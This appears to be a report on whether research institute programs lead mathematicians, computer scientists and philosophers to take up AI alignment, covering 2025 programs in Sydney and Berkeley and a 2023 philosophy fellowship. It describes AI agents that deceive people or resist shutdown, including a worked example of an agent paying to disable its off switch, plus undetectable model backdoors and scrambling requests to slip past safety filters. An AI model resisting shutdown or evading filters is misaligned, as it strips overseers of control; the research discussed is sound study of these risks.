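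| Person | Position at the time | Relation to the program | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volovich | Postdoc | Already at KITP | Switched field |
| Roiban | Postdoc | Already in Santa Barbara | Still working on the theme 13 years later |
| Kardar | Professor | Repeated visits | Added biology to his physics |
| Rahi | Graduate student | Inspired by a program his supervisor helped organize | Moved to biophysics |
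| Tobias | Organizer of a parallel program | Dropped in on talks | Gained a long-term collaborator |
| Spiegelhalter | Established statistician | Participant | Improved his existing work |

### The programs that don't make the brochure

Institutes choose which programs to write about. The article on neural networks is one of six published for INI's 20th birthday, and Plus' *The Isaac Newton Institute* (2012) says that INI asked for them. KITP's timeline of its first 40 years describes about 20 programs, which is the number the institute now runs in a year and a half.

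Even if every story is true, the stories can't show how often a visit causes a scientist to change direction. Suppose an institute has hosted 20,000 visitors, and one in 1,000 would have changed direction dramatically at about that time even without visiting. The institute would have 20 sincere and grateful accounts of changes it didn't cause, enough to fill its reports for years.

Fundraising also influences which stories institutes tell. In 2020 KITP named an endowment for its early-career scientists its top fundraising priority, and in 2022 its newsletter presented "Collider Physics" as a story about postdocs. The shorter version in the timeline mentions Witten's lecture but not the three postdocs.

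The stories do point to effects that other methods, such as counting papers or co-authors, can miss. KITP reports that two participants in a 2014 program on drug resistance discussed an online tool for tracking influenza. The tool was running by the next year, and its successor, Nextstrain, won an international prize in 2017.

The institutes rarely describe programs that led nowhere. Kim told KITP that "in publications you only see the success stories," which was a remark about scientific papers but is also true of impact reports. The clearest complaint in these documents comes from an MSRI fellow who called an online program "completely useless" and thought the institute should have postponed it.

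One program in KITP's timeline did turn out badly. In 2006 the institute quickly gathered scientists in Santa Barbara to discuss the "supersolid," after an experiment seemed to show that part of a block of frozen helium could move through the rest without friction. Moses Chan, whose laboratory had reported the effect, later repeated the experiment with a redesigned apparatus and reported in 2012 that the effect was gone. The participants had good reason to take the subject seriously, and some may have spent years on it. Eight years after Chan's correction, KITP's timeline still listed the program as a response to "a startling experimental discovery" and didn't mention the correction.

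## Alignment programs for mathematicians and computer scientists in Sydney and Berkeley

In 2025, two institutes used their visiting programs to bring mathematicians and computer scientists to AI safety. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute spent six weeks on the mathematics of the subject, and the Simons Institute in Berkeley spent a week on it within a longer program on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is too early to look for changes in participants' research agendas, because two years won't have passed until April 2027 for the Berkeley week and December 2027 for Sydney. But the schedules and the careers of the best-known speakers are public, so one can already check who was new to the subject and who had moved to it earlier.

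### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney program, called a focus period, ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Its organizers were Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies pure mathematics to alignment; Susan Wei of Monash University; and Geordie Williamson, the pure mathematician who directs the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. The institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* states their premise that many mathematicians want to contribute "but lack a clear entry point into the subject." The main aim was to work out guiding questions with the help of experts in AI development.

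Under the switching rule, a visit could plausibly help by supplying a good open question. But the organizers' premise also makes a selection effect likely, since a mathematician who already wants to work on alignment might have found a problem at home a few months later without the visit.

The published schedule has 30 entries. A few introduced the field, including a question session with Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), another on AI policy, and a discussion called "Making sense of alignment agendas." Well over half covered two lines of mathematical research.

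### Which solution does a network learn?

A neural network can contain billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and many different settings of them fit the training data about equally well. Networks with different settings may work differently inside and therefore behave differently in situations the training data didn't cover. Alignment researchers want to know which kind of setting training will produce.

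Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, answers this for an idealized learner that starts with every setting as a possibility and weights each by how well it fits the data. After n training examples, the weight on the region around a solution depends on

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error per example. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, describes how fast the region of well-fitting settings shrinks as one demands a closer fit. The region with the lowest F gets most of the weight.

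Suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the error is a² + b², the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc that covers about 0.008% of the possibilities. If the error is a²b², a setting fits well whenever either parameter is close to zero, and 5.6% of the possibilities have an error below 0.0001, about 700 times as many. The learning coefficient is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In the second case, the settings with zero error form two lines, and the point where they cross is a singularity. Algebraic geometers have long studied such points, so some of them can contribute here.

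The formula also predicts sudden changes. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, F is about 179 for the simple solution and 445 for the complicated one, so the formula predicts the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the values are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it predicts the complicated one. A learner could therefore switch from one internal method to another as it sees more data, and only a small drop in its average error would show the change.

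Several Sydney talks covered questions the theory leaves open. Simon Pepin Lehalleur explained that the theory alone doesn't establish how the structure of whatever produced the data appears in the geometry. Ronan Hitchcock discussed sampling methods that seem to measure this geometry in very large networks, although nobody understands well why they work. It is also unclear how closely ordinary training resembles the idealized learner. A geometer or probabilist could start on questions like these with tools they already have.

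### What would an ideal agent do?

The other line of research studies how a perfectly rational machine would learn and act. Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo lectured on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight.

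Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind presented AIXI, an agent that applies the same idea to action. It considers all the programs that might describe its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but AIXI is defined exactly, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

AIXI assumes that one of its programs describes the environment correctly. But a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so the world will normally be more complicated than anything the agent can consider. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, lectured on imprecise probability as a way to handle this problem. The agent works with a range of probabilities and picks the action with the best guaranteed result.

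For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. A bet that pays $10 on heads is worth at least $4 on average, and one that pays $10 on tails is worth at least $3. If the alternative is a certain $3.50, the agent should bet on heads. The guarantee holds for any probability in that range, so the agent doesn't need an exact model of the coin. A similar guarantee for an AI system would hold in many situations its designers had not modeled in detail.

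Kosoy gave seven of the 30 sessions. In the last of them, Kosoy argued that alignment requires mathematical and philosophical rigor and proposed a path for the research.

### Insiders on the stage

The schedule names 17 speakers. Deciding which of them do safety research takes some judgment, because the organizers define it so broadly that much of the mathematics of machine learning could count.

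| Background | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety or governance | Murfet, Lau, Kosoy, Chris Olah (Anthropic), Chris Elliott, Liam Carroll, Beba Cibralic |
| Working on theories that alignment researchers already use | Hutter, Wyeth, Wei, Pepin Lehalleur, Hitchcock, Will Troiani, Andy Gordon |
| Established in a neighboring field | Shafi Goldwasser (cryptography), Peter Bartlett (statistical learning theory) |
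| Topic not given | Vinayak Pathak |

Goldwasser and Bartlett, the two most prominent speakers from neighboring fields, spoke on 10 December, two days before the end. Bartlett presented joint work on why neural networks can learn better when training steps are so large that the error goes up and down at first. Goldwasser spoke about using interactive proofs, which she helped invent in the 1980s, to build trust in machine learning. Neither talk required a new research agenda. Hutter, too, presented the theory he is known for, Lau's technical talk came from his doctoral thesis, and Wei gave the same talk at a data science workshop that week.

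An earlier notice, *Focus period* (Meister, 2025), listed Bartlett as a key participant, so he may have stayed beyond his lecture. It also listed the physicist Jim Crutchfield, who is not among the speakers on the later schedule.

A list of speakers is poor evidence of who moved into a new field. Organizers ask people who know a subject to teach it, so any mathematicians looking for an entry point were probably in the audience, whose names aren't in the published schedule. The order of the talks may not have suited them well, either. The introductory talk on singular learning theory came on 9 December, after several more advanced ones, whereas the Isaac Newton Institute's movement program began with a summer school. But the schedule omits at least one of Wyeth's lectures, so it may also omit earlier introductions.

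One mathematician in Sydney, Murfet, had certainly changed his research agenda. He gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, according to Resolution, an alignment research organization he helped found in 2026. But he had joined Timaeus by April 2025, when he spoke in Berkeley, so the focus period can't have caused his move and was instead a result of it.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute was already interested in AI safety, having sponsored an Australian forum on the subject in November 2024, which it describes in *Reflections on the inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum*. Its next special semester, from July to November 2027, is on nonlinear differential equations, so mathematicians who found a problem in 2025 will have to keep up their contacts another way. The institute's *2025 End-of-year message* (2025) recommends a filmed conversation between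 Murfet, Hutter and Wyeth to people who want to get involved.

### A week in Berkeley

The Simons Institute and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, jointly organized and paid for a program on large language models that ran from February to May 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Siva Reddy from Montreal, Sasha Rush of Cornell and Umesh Vazirani of the Simons Institute organized the program's safety workshop from 14 to 18 April.

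IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop as "futuristic" and concerned with keeping a superintelligent system safe. It lists 23 speakers. Eight came from OpenAI, Anthropic, safety nonprofits or British government bodies, and most of the others were university researchers in machine learning. Goldwasser and Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist, came from more distant fields and, like the outsiders in Sydney, brought methods they already used. Piliouras spoke about debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide which is right.

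Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on neural networks, gave a public lecture on the second day. IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* summarizes his argument. AI companies are building agents that plan and pursue goals, and researchers have found in experiments that such agents can deceive people or try to preserve themselves. Bengio proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Such a system could help with research and check the actions of agents that other people build.

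The summary ends with the hope that these arguments will motivate other researchers to take the same path. A lecture by a Turing Award winner at one of the field's main institutes can raise a topic's standing, but it does much less to help someone find a collaborator.

IVADO also paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend. In IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), participants praised the depth of the discussions and how openly people shared unfinished work. IVADO doesn't say how many of the 32 were professors, how many already worked on safety, or what any of them did next.

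An inexpensive way to measure the workshop's effect would be to compare the people who received IVADO travel grants with any applicants IVADO turned down. Both groups wanted to come, and those turned down could have watched the talks online, so any difference between them would mainly reflect what people gained from attending in person.

### The Montreal semester and what Berkeley did next

IVADO followed the workshop with a semester in Montreal called "Autonomous LLM Agents: Risks and Scientific Challenges." According to IVADO, it ran from 12 August to 19 November 2025 and consisted of a four-day bootcamp, a four-day workshop and a three-day workshop. The organizers included Bengio, Reddy and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, who had all spoken at the April workshop. A follow-up like this should help visitors continue a collaboration, at least those who live in Canada.

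However, the semester was about making agents more capable as well as safer. *Remarks from IVADO's First Workshop on Improving the Capabilities and Safety* (Tur, 2025) links it to growing excitement about what agents can do. The agenda in IVADO's *1er atelier : Évaluer et améliorer les capacités et la sécurité des agents* includes a talk called "The Path to Superhuman Computer Use" and one by Bengio on avoiding catastrophic risks from uncontrolled agents. A professor who attended both could have started work on either subject afterwards. Counting how many participants changed their research agendas after a program like this therefore requires reading their papers, because a paper with "agents" in its title could be about either subject.

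The November workshop had more on safety. Zambrano (2026) reports in *When AI Becomes Agentic* that Reddy traced when a language model acquires its values during training. Reddy found that the stage in which the model imitates example answers matters more than the later stage in which it learns from human preferences, though many in the audience had expected the later stage to be the answer. Aaron Courville, who had spoken in Berkeley about negotiation and social dilemmas, presented a way to train agents to cooperate in such dilemmas. He and Reddy stayed with safety-related topics from April to November, but they are Montreal researchers who already worked on these questions.

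Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, well known for her work on the ethics of privacy, gave a talk called "Human Extinction is Not the Worst that Could Happen." According to Zambrano's summary, her subjects were privacy, accountability, disinformation and the alignment of ethical values. She had worked on the first two for decades, so she is another senior scholar who could contribute to a safety program without leaving her own field.

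In Berkeley, the next semester programs were on other topics. Kannan (2025), in *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2026*, announced one on federated and collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together. The Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026* (2025) lists two, on spectral theory and on pseudorandomness, and its *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (2026) lists one on symmetry in computation. These topics are weak evidence about the workshop's influence, because institutes plan far ahead; Kannan, for example, announced the spring 2026 program two months before the workshop. I would expect the workshop to first influence proposals in the call that closed in June 2026, for programs in fall 2027 or later.

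The institute has also held smaller events on related subjects, including an AI governance workshop advertised to the public in Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop*.

### Goldwasser's path from cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser spoke in both Berkeley and Sydney and then helped to found an institute for AI safety, but the dates rule out counting her as a success for the programs.

Cryptographers had studied machine learning since the 1980s, mainly to prove that some things are impossible to learn efficiently. Goldwasser co-authored one such result in 2014. In *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, a 2018 lecture to the field's main conference, she named "Cryptography for Safe Machine Learning" as the next frontier. She listed eight challenges, including keeping training data private, proving that nobody has tampered with a model, and resisting inputs altered to fool it. Her "holy grail" was a model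 that an attacker could fool only by solving a problem as hard as breaking a code.

Goldwasser kept returning to the subject. Columbia University's *Safe Machine Learning* announced a lecture by her in November 2019, and she addressed a leading machine learning conference in *Robustness, Verification, Privacy* (Goldwasser, 2020). In 2022 she and several colleagues published a paper arguing that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no one can feasibly detect. All of this came at least two and a half years before the Berkeley workshop. She was also the Simons Institute's director in 2019 and 2020, so she was a host there rather than a visitor.

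The programs might still have influenced her later work. The dangers in the 2018 lecture came mostly from people who steal data, corrupt models or misuse them, whereas her talk in Berkeley was about AI safety, and her new institute is about superintelligence. But she was taking up the broader subject in several places at once. In July 2025 she joined the advisory board of the UK's Alignment Project, a grant program. That autumn she ran a reading group on machine learning and cryptography with Yael Kalai, Jonathan Shafer and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

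One talk to the group illustrates what a cryptographer can add. Greg Gluch, a postdoc who works with Goldwasser, presented a proof that developers can't achieve alignment only by filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Roughly, someone can scramble a harmful request so that a powerful model can unscramble it but a filter with less computing power can't in the time available. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, so answering this new question took few new tools.

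In 2026 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. RESI aims to base AI safety on precise definitions, as cryptographers did with the security of secret codes, which people once patched after each break. It also plans an active visitor program, which is again a result of senior scientists changing their agenda.

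### Other routes into alignment

Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin had spent most of about 25 years studying quantum computers when OpenAI recruited him in 2022. He took a two-year leave to work there, about 17 times as long as the Sydney program. He describes what followed in *Theory and AI Alignment*. He now has a three-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving to build a group that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, and in December 2025 he was looking for doctoral students and postdocs to join it.

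Aaronson's best-known result from the leave is a way to mark text as the work of a particular AI. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next word and then picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, the program uses a secret key to generate a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible word, then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). Each word still has its original probability of being picked, so the text is no worse. But the chosen words tend to have a high r, and anyone with the key can detect this in a long enough passage. OpenAI never used the scheme, although Google DeepMind adopted something very similar.

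More than two years after he started working on alignment, Aaronson had a grant, students and papers in the field, so he comes close to this report's definition of an agenda change. But he still works on quantum computing and describes his alignment work as "moonlighting." He seems to have added a second subject to his first, as Mehran Kardar did when he took up biology.

He also writes that the central difficulty has been finding good problems, because nearly all recent progress in alignment has come from experiments. He says "I still don't feel like I have any systematic answer" to the question of what theorists can do, only a collection of separate problems, and he invites alignment researchers to send him more. If someone with his ability and two years inside a leading AI company found good questions scarce, six weeks of lectures may not supply enough of them for a roomful of mathematicians.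 But the Sydney organizers set out to address this shortage, and a single list of well-chosen questions could help many people who never visited.

Bengio came to AI safety by yet another route. He had spent his career making neural networks more capable, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he began to warn publicly about their dangers. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing his Scientist AI. He had been arguing for AI safety for two years when he lectured in Berkeley.

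| Person | Earlier field | Early sign of the move | Part in the 2025 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser | Cryptography | Lecture in 2018 | Speaker in Berkeley and Sydney |
| Aaronson | Quantum computing | Leave at OpenAI from 2022 | Not on either schedule |
| Bengio | Neural networks | Public warnings in 2023 | Organizer in Berkeley and Montreal |
| Murfet | Pure mathematics | At Timaeus by April 2025 | Organizer in Sydney, speaker in Berkeley |
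| Boaz Barak | Theoretical computer science | At OpenAI by April 2025 | Speaker in Berkeley |

Barak, a Harvard professor, has taught a course on AI safety there in 2025 and 2026 (lectures at Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety*), which is good evidence of a lasting interest. None of the five took their first step into alignment because of a thematic program on it. Two went to work at an AI company, and Murfet joined a nonprofit. These are famous cases, though, and people who become famous for a move have usually made it early. The table would miss less prominent professors who took up alignment after a week in Berkeley.

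### AI progress as a rival explanation

Programs on polar climate or number theory deal with subjects that change slowly. AI changed a great deal between when the organizers planned the alignment programs and when anyone could measure their effects. Many researchers have taken up alignment for that reason alone, and some of them will also have attended a program.

Suppose that 40 theorists attend a program in 2025, and two years later 8 of them work mainly on alignment. Among 40 similar theorists followed from 2018 to 2020, only 1 made that switch, so the program appears to have moved 7 people. If, however, 5 of 40 similar theorists who did not attend in 2025 had also switched by 2027, the estimate falls to 3. These numbers are invented, but if interest in alignment is growing, a comparison with the earlier group will overstate the program's effect.

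Interest in alignment research is almost certainly growing. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In June 2026, STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, held a workshop whose organizers wanted theorists to see trustworthy AI as a natural area for their work. Funding has grown as well. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in only six weeks.

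AI progress affects both sides of the switching rule. It makes alignment look more important, so a good question in the field is worth more. It may also make a mathematician's old field less valuable to them, since AI systems can now do some of the work. Resolution points to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem that an AI system disproved in 2026. AI progress may also make alignment easier to learn, because a newcomer can ask a chatbot to explain a paper.

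The complexity theorist from the earlier example can illustrate the first of these effects. The theorist originally thought that a good question in the new field would be worth 20 papers. The table leaves everything else as it was and raises only that value:

| Value of a good question | Net value of moving without a visit | After a visit, contacts lapse | After a visit, one collaboration continues | Value of staying |
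|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 9.75 | 10.25 | 10 |
| 24 | 9.4 | 12.55 | 13.05 | 10 |
| 26 | 10.6 | 13.95 | 14.45 | 10 |

At 20, the theorist moves only if they visit and keep a collaborator. At 24, the visit is enough, even if every contact lapses. At 26, the theorist moves without visiting. Progress in AI can therefore make a program more effective for a while, as more people come close enough to moving that a visit can change their decision, and then make it unnecessary for the same people. In all three rows, the theorist could later appear on a director's list of visitors who now work on alignment.

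A comparison group from the same years doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mathematicians who were already curious about alignment are probably more affected by news about AI, and they are also more likely to accept an invitation. Invitees who declined, as in the Dagstuhl study, would make a better comparison group, especially if the organizers recorded their reasons. Someone who wanted to come to Sydney in November 2025 but had to teach has seen the same news as the participants and had a similar interest beforehand.

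AI progress can't explain every case in the same way. Goldwasser gave her lecture four years before ChatGPT's release, and Aaronson also joined OpenAI before then, when far fewer people took the subject seriously. But RESI's founders cite the pace of AI as a reason to act now, writing of a "limited window" in which people are still deciding how superintelligent systems will work. Resolution's founders think such systems may arrive within a few years.

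If they are right, a program could be worthwhile even if all its visitors would have taken up alignment eventually. Bringing ten good mathematicians into the field a year earlier adds ten years of work when it may matter most. A single check two years after the program would miss this gain if the comparison group had caught up by then. Evaluators would need to record when each person began, for instance by the date of their first paper or grant on alignment.

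## A seven-month AI safety fellowship for philosophers

It is too early to tell whether the Sydney focus period changed its participants' agendas, but an earlier residency is old enough to check. From January to August 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, brought a dozen philosophers to San Francisco to work full time on AI safety. At least five were still publishing on the subject in 2025 or later, but only one of those five clearly held a senior post when the fellowship began.

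### Full-time work on a new subject

The Center for AI Safety wanted philosophers because it considered the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" (*About Us*). Fellows would find an unclear concept in the AI safety literature, analyze it, and publish the result to guide other researchers and decision-makers. The organizers also hoped to encourage such research among academic philosophers who did not attend (*CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*).

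The PhilJobs advertisement, *Research Fellow*, offered a $60,000 grant, $20,000 for housing, travel costs, and free daily lunch and dinner. Applicants needed a doctorate in philosophy or a place in a doctoral program, but no experience with AI. The advertisement encouraged professors to apply, although Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) had announced the fellowship as being for doctoral students and postdocs.

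In the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, someone asked whether fellows could continue their own research. The organizers replied that they could do unrelated work only in their free time. This is much stricter than the older institutes' programs, where visitors can spend an afternoon on their own research. The restriction makes fellows more likely to take up the new subject, but it puts off people who already have a research program they like.

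Fellows had seminars, reading groups and 13 guest speakers. Four of the speakers were AI researchers, and most of the others were well-known philosophers, including Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul of Yale and Hilary Greaves of Oxford. So the program attracted senior philosophers, but mainly as speakers.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship in February 2023. The money also paid for prizes at a machine learning conference and a workshop on adversarial robustness (an AI system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it). At the advertised rate, 12 fellows would have received $960,000 in grants and housing, or $80,000 each, leaving $473,000 for everything else. The amount per fellow is more than five times the $15,000 per visitor assumed in the earlier cost illustration.

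### The fellows

Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the Australian Catholic University, had the most senior title. Dmitri Gallow was a senior research fellow at the same university. Cameron Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark and Nathaniel Sharadin of the University of Hong Kong were assistant professors. Nick Laskowski of the University of Maryland was also an assistant professor, according to a later profile, MINT's *Nick Laskowski*.

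The other seven were earlier in their careers. Bill D'Alessandro was a postdoc in Munich. Elliott Thornley, Robert Long and Frank Hong had recently finished their doctorates, and Jacqueline Harding, Mitchell Barrington and Harry Lloyd were still working on theirs.

None of their profiles mentions tenure. Associate professors usually have a permanent post and assistant professors usually don't, so Goldstein probably counts as a senior researcher. Gallow might too, depending on his contract. That makes one or two permanent posts among twelve people.

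At least one fellow had already begun to work on AI. Kirk-Giannini turned part of his research to AI and ethics as a graduate student, according to Rutgers University–Newark. Long had probably begun too, since he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute during his doctorate. The advertisement names the institute among organizations that want philosophers with experience in AI safety. Thornley is the clearest newcomer, since the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* lists several articles from 2021 to 2023, all on ethics. The Center could read the other fellows' publication lists up to 2022 to determine whether they had already worked on AI.

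### An agent that leaves its off switch alone

Thornley's best-known work from the fellowship, *The Shutdown Problem*, addresses the old worry that a capable AI system might resist being turned off. It asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents with some innocent-looking properties will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

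To see the difficulty, suppose an AI agent runs a business and cares only about profit. It will earn $10 million if it runs all year and $2 million if someone presses its shutdown button in the spring, and it considers these equally likely. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth $6 million on average. If disabling the button costs $1 million, the agent is certain to make $9 million by doing so, and it disables the button.

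Its designers could credit the agent with a bonus for shutting down. A bonus of exactly $8 million makes the two outcomes equally good. With a larger bonus, the agent would try to get someone to press the button. Even the exact bonus fails when circumstances change. For example, if a new customer raises the full-year profit to $11 million, the agent would again pay up to $500,000 to disable the button.

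Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Designers would train the agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would prefer $11 million to $10 million over a full year, and $3 million to $2 million before a spring shutdown, but it would have no preference between the full year and the shutdown.

This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between careers in law and music would choose law if the firm offered another $1,000, but someone who can't decide between them usually still can't after that offer. Likewise, the new customer gives Thornley's agent no reason to pay for a longer run.

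Thornley already had most of the tools for this. One of his 2022 articles deals with similar gaps in the ranking of possible populations, so he had much less to learn than a philosopher of language would have. The theorems also left him plenty to work on, because a proof about ideal agents doesn't show how to train a real one. He has since worked on training too, and one of his July 2026 posts is about a training method for language models.

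Several other fellows also applied ideas from ethics and decision theory:

- Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asked how to divide resources between people and future AI systems that could get far more well-being from them. Total utilitarianism would give everything to the AI. Hong argues that every existing theory that ranks outcomes by well-being alone does the same, at least if one should always bring about the best outcome.
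- Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argued for training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good would come of them. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, was more skeptical of moral rules as a route to safety, even rules that forbid doing harm.
- Gallow examined the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that, on Gallow's analysis, some traditional versions of it may fail if we know nothing about the system's goals.

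Gallow's paper is a sign that the organizers were willing to recruit skeptics. The fellowship's advertisement had listed criticism of the existing literature as a possible project.

### Papers and a special issue

The Center for AI Safety's program page lists 18 original papers by the fellows, "soon to be published." By the end of the year, the Center's *AISN #28* (2023) put the count at 21 and also listed three workshops, two planned books and several opinion pieces. The fellows averaged nearly two papers each, which is impressive for people new to a subject.

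However, many of these papers were drafts. The program page's dated list, which runs to October 2023, names 13 papers and gives a journal for only four. Thornley's first draft appeared on 20 February, six weeks after the fellowship began. Another paper, a survey of deception by AI systems, had Center staff among its authors. The drafts also took time to become articles. D'Alessandro circulated his paper on moral rules in May 2023, and the journal published it online in June 2024 and in an issue dated 2025. A count of the fellows' publications two years after the program would therefore include some papers they wrote during it.

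Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's founder, edited the AI safety special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, and received more than 30 submissions. Digitale Bibliotheek, a Dutch library catalog, lists 22 items in the issue. The authors include Iason Gabriel, Herman Cappelen and David Thorstad, none of whom had been a fellow. Thorstad argues in his article against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence.

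A special issue gives philosophers a respectable place to publish on a new topic, so those who never visited risk less of their reputation by working on it. The organizers could therefore reasonably hope to reach the wider profession. But some contributors would have written their papers anyway and sent them to another journal.

### Where the fellows went

Seven of the 12 have left enough of a record to show what they did afterwards:

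| Fellow | Position when the fellowship began | Later position | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein | Associate professor | Associate professor, Hong Kong | AI safety, epistemology, language; article on AI risk in December 2025 |
| Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor | Rutgers University–Newark | Two articles on AI safety in 2025, among many other interests |
| Laskowski | Assistant professor | Assistant professor, Maryland | Mainly moral and social philosophy, with some work on AI |
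| D'Alessandro | Postdoc | Assistant professor, William & Mary | Philosophy of science, mathematics and AI; survey of AI safety in 2025 |
| Thornley | New doctorate | Postdoc, MIT | AI alignment, with posts up to July 2026 |
| Hong | New doctorate | Postdoc, Hong Kong (planned in 2023) | Article on AI and well-being in 2024 |
| Harding | Doctoral student | Doctoral student, Stanford (as of 2024) | Philosophy of AI and cognitive science; article on AI safety in 2025 |

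Thornley, Goldstein and Harding seem to work mainly on AI. Kirk-Giannini and D'Alessandro still work on it alongside other subjects, and apparently so does Laskowski. The number working mainly on AI could be higher than three, because the Center's profiles of Sharadin, Gallow, Long, Barrington and Lloyd date from around the fellowship and may not reflect their current work.

The count also depends on the definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that definition, a philosopher who studies whether chatbots mislead their users is doing AI safety. A funder interested only in keeping very powerful systems under control would count fewer people.

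Two of the fellows meet the stricter test of new work at least two years after the program ended (after August 2025). Thornley now describes himself as working on AI alignment. In an earlier profile, under the name EJT, he wrote that his work so far was mostly about future generations and "going forward, it will mostly be about AI." He also supervised AI safety projects in 2025 for FIG, a part-time research program for postgraduate students. Goldstein wrote his dissertation on a technical theory of meaning, but Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* now lists AI safety first among his research subjects.

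Kirk-Giannini, Harding and D'Alessandro probably pass too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) surveyed the parts of AI safety that philosophers can contribute to. Neither this survey nor Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article is on the Center's 2023 list, so both are probably new work rather than work from the fellowship.

Both of these articles have two fellows as authors, which fits the switching rule's prediction about continuing collaborations. Some fellows may also have had colleagues to talk to. Goldstein moved to the University of Hong Kong, where Sharadin taught and Hong planned to take up a postdoc. A laboratory there on AI and humanity had scheduled a workshop for March 2024. But the causation may run the other way. People who had already decided to stay with AI may have sought out co-authors and departments that shared their interest.

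### Changing an agenda or choosing a career

Thornley changed subject more clearly than anyone else, but he had finished his doctorate only the year before. He had no laboratory, students or long reputation to give up, and he needed a job. For someone in that position, seven paid months in a growing field can make sense for career reasons as well as intellectual ones. The same is true of Harding, who hadn't yet finished a dissertation, and to some extent of D'Alessandro, who became an assistant professor afterwards.

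These are good results for a program meant to bring talented people into AI safety, but they don't show that a residency can redirect an established scientist. Most of the evidence on that question is Goldstein's case. He kept working on the subject, but he also changed universities, so other events in his career may have mattered as much as the fellowship.

The cost per person depends on which fellows count. If the fellowship deserves full credit for all five who were still publishing on AI safety in 2025 or later, the $960,000 in grants and housing comes to $192,000 each. Full credit is unlikely, given Kirk-Giannini's earlier interest. If the goal was to change the agenda of senior researchers and only Goldstein counts, the cost was $960,000 for one person.

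The fellows also changed subject during an AI boom. Excitement about ChatGPT could easily explain why they stayed, but not why they applied, because applications closed on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before its release. As with IVADO's travel grants, unsuccessful applicants would make a good comparison group, especially the philosophers the organizers interviewed but didn't select.

### Pairing newcomers with mentors

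Philosophers at the Center often worked with one another. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) instead pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, law and mathematics with mentors who already work on alignment. This should help with two terms in the switching rule, since a mentor can both suggest a good question and become a collaborator.

*Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes the summer of 2023, when PIBBSS had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows worked remotely for the first half of the three-month program and together in Prague for the second. They wrote reports on their plans and progress at the start, middle and end, then presented their results at a public symposium that drew about 170 people. One fellow reported about ten actual or potential new collaborators.

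The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc. Nora and Dusan were "positively surprised by the degree of lasting commitment" among the fellows, and reported that alumni had joined safety organizations or begun teaching courses on the subject. But they wrote this within about a year of the program, too early to tell how long the commitment would last.

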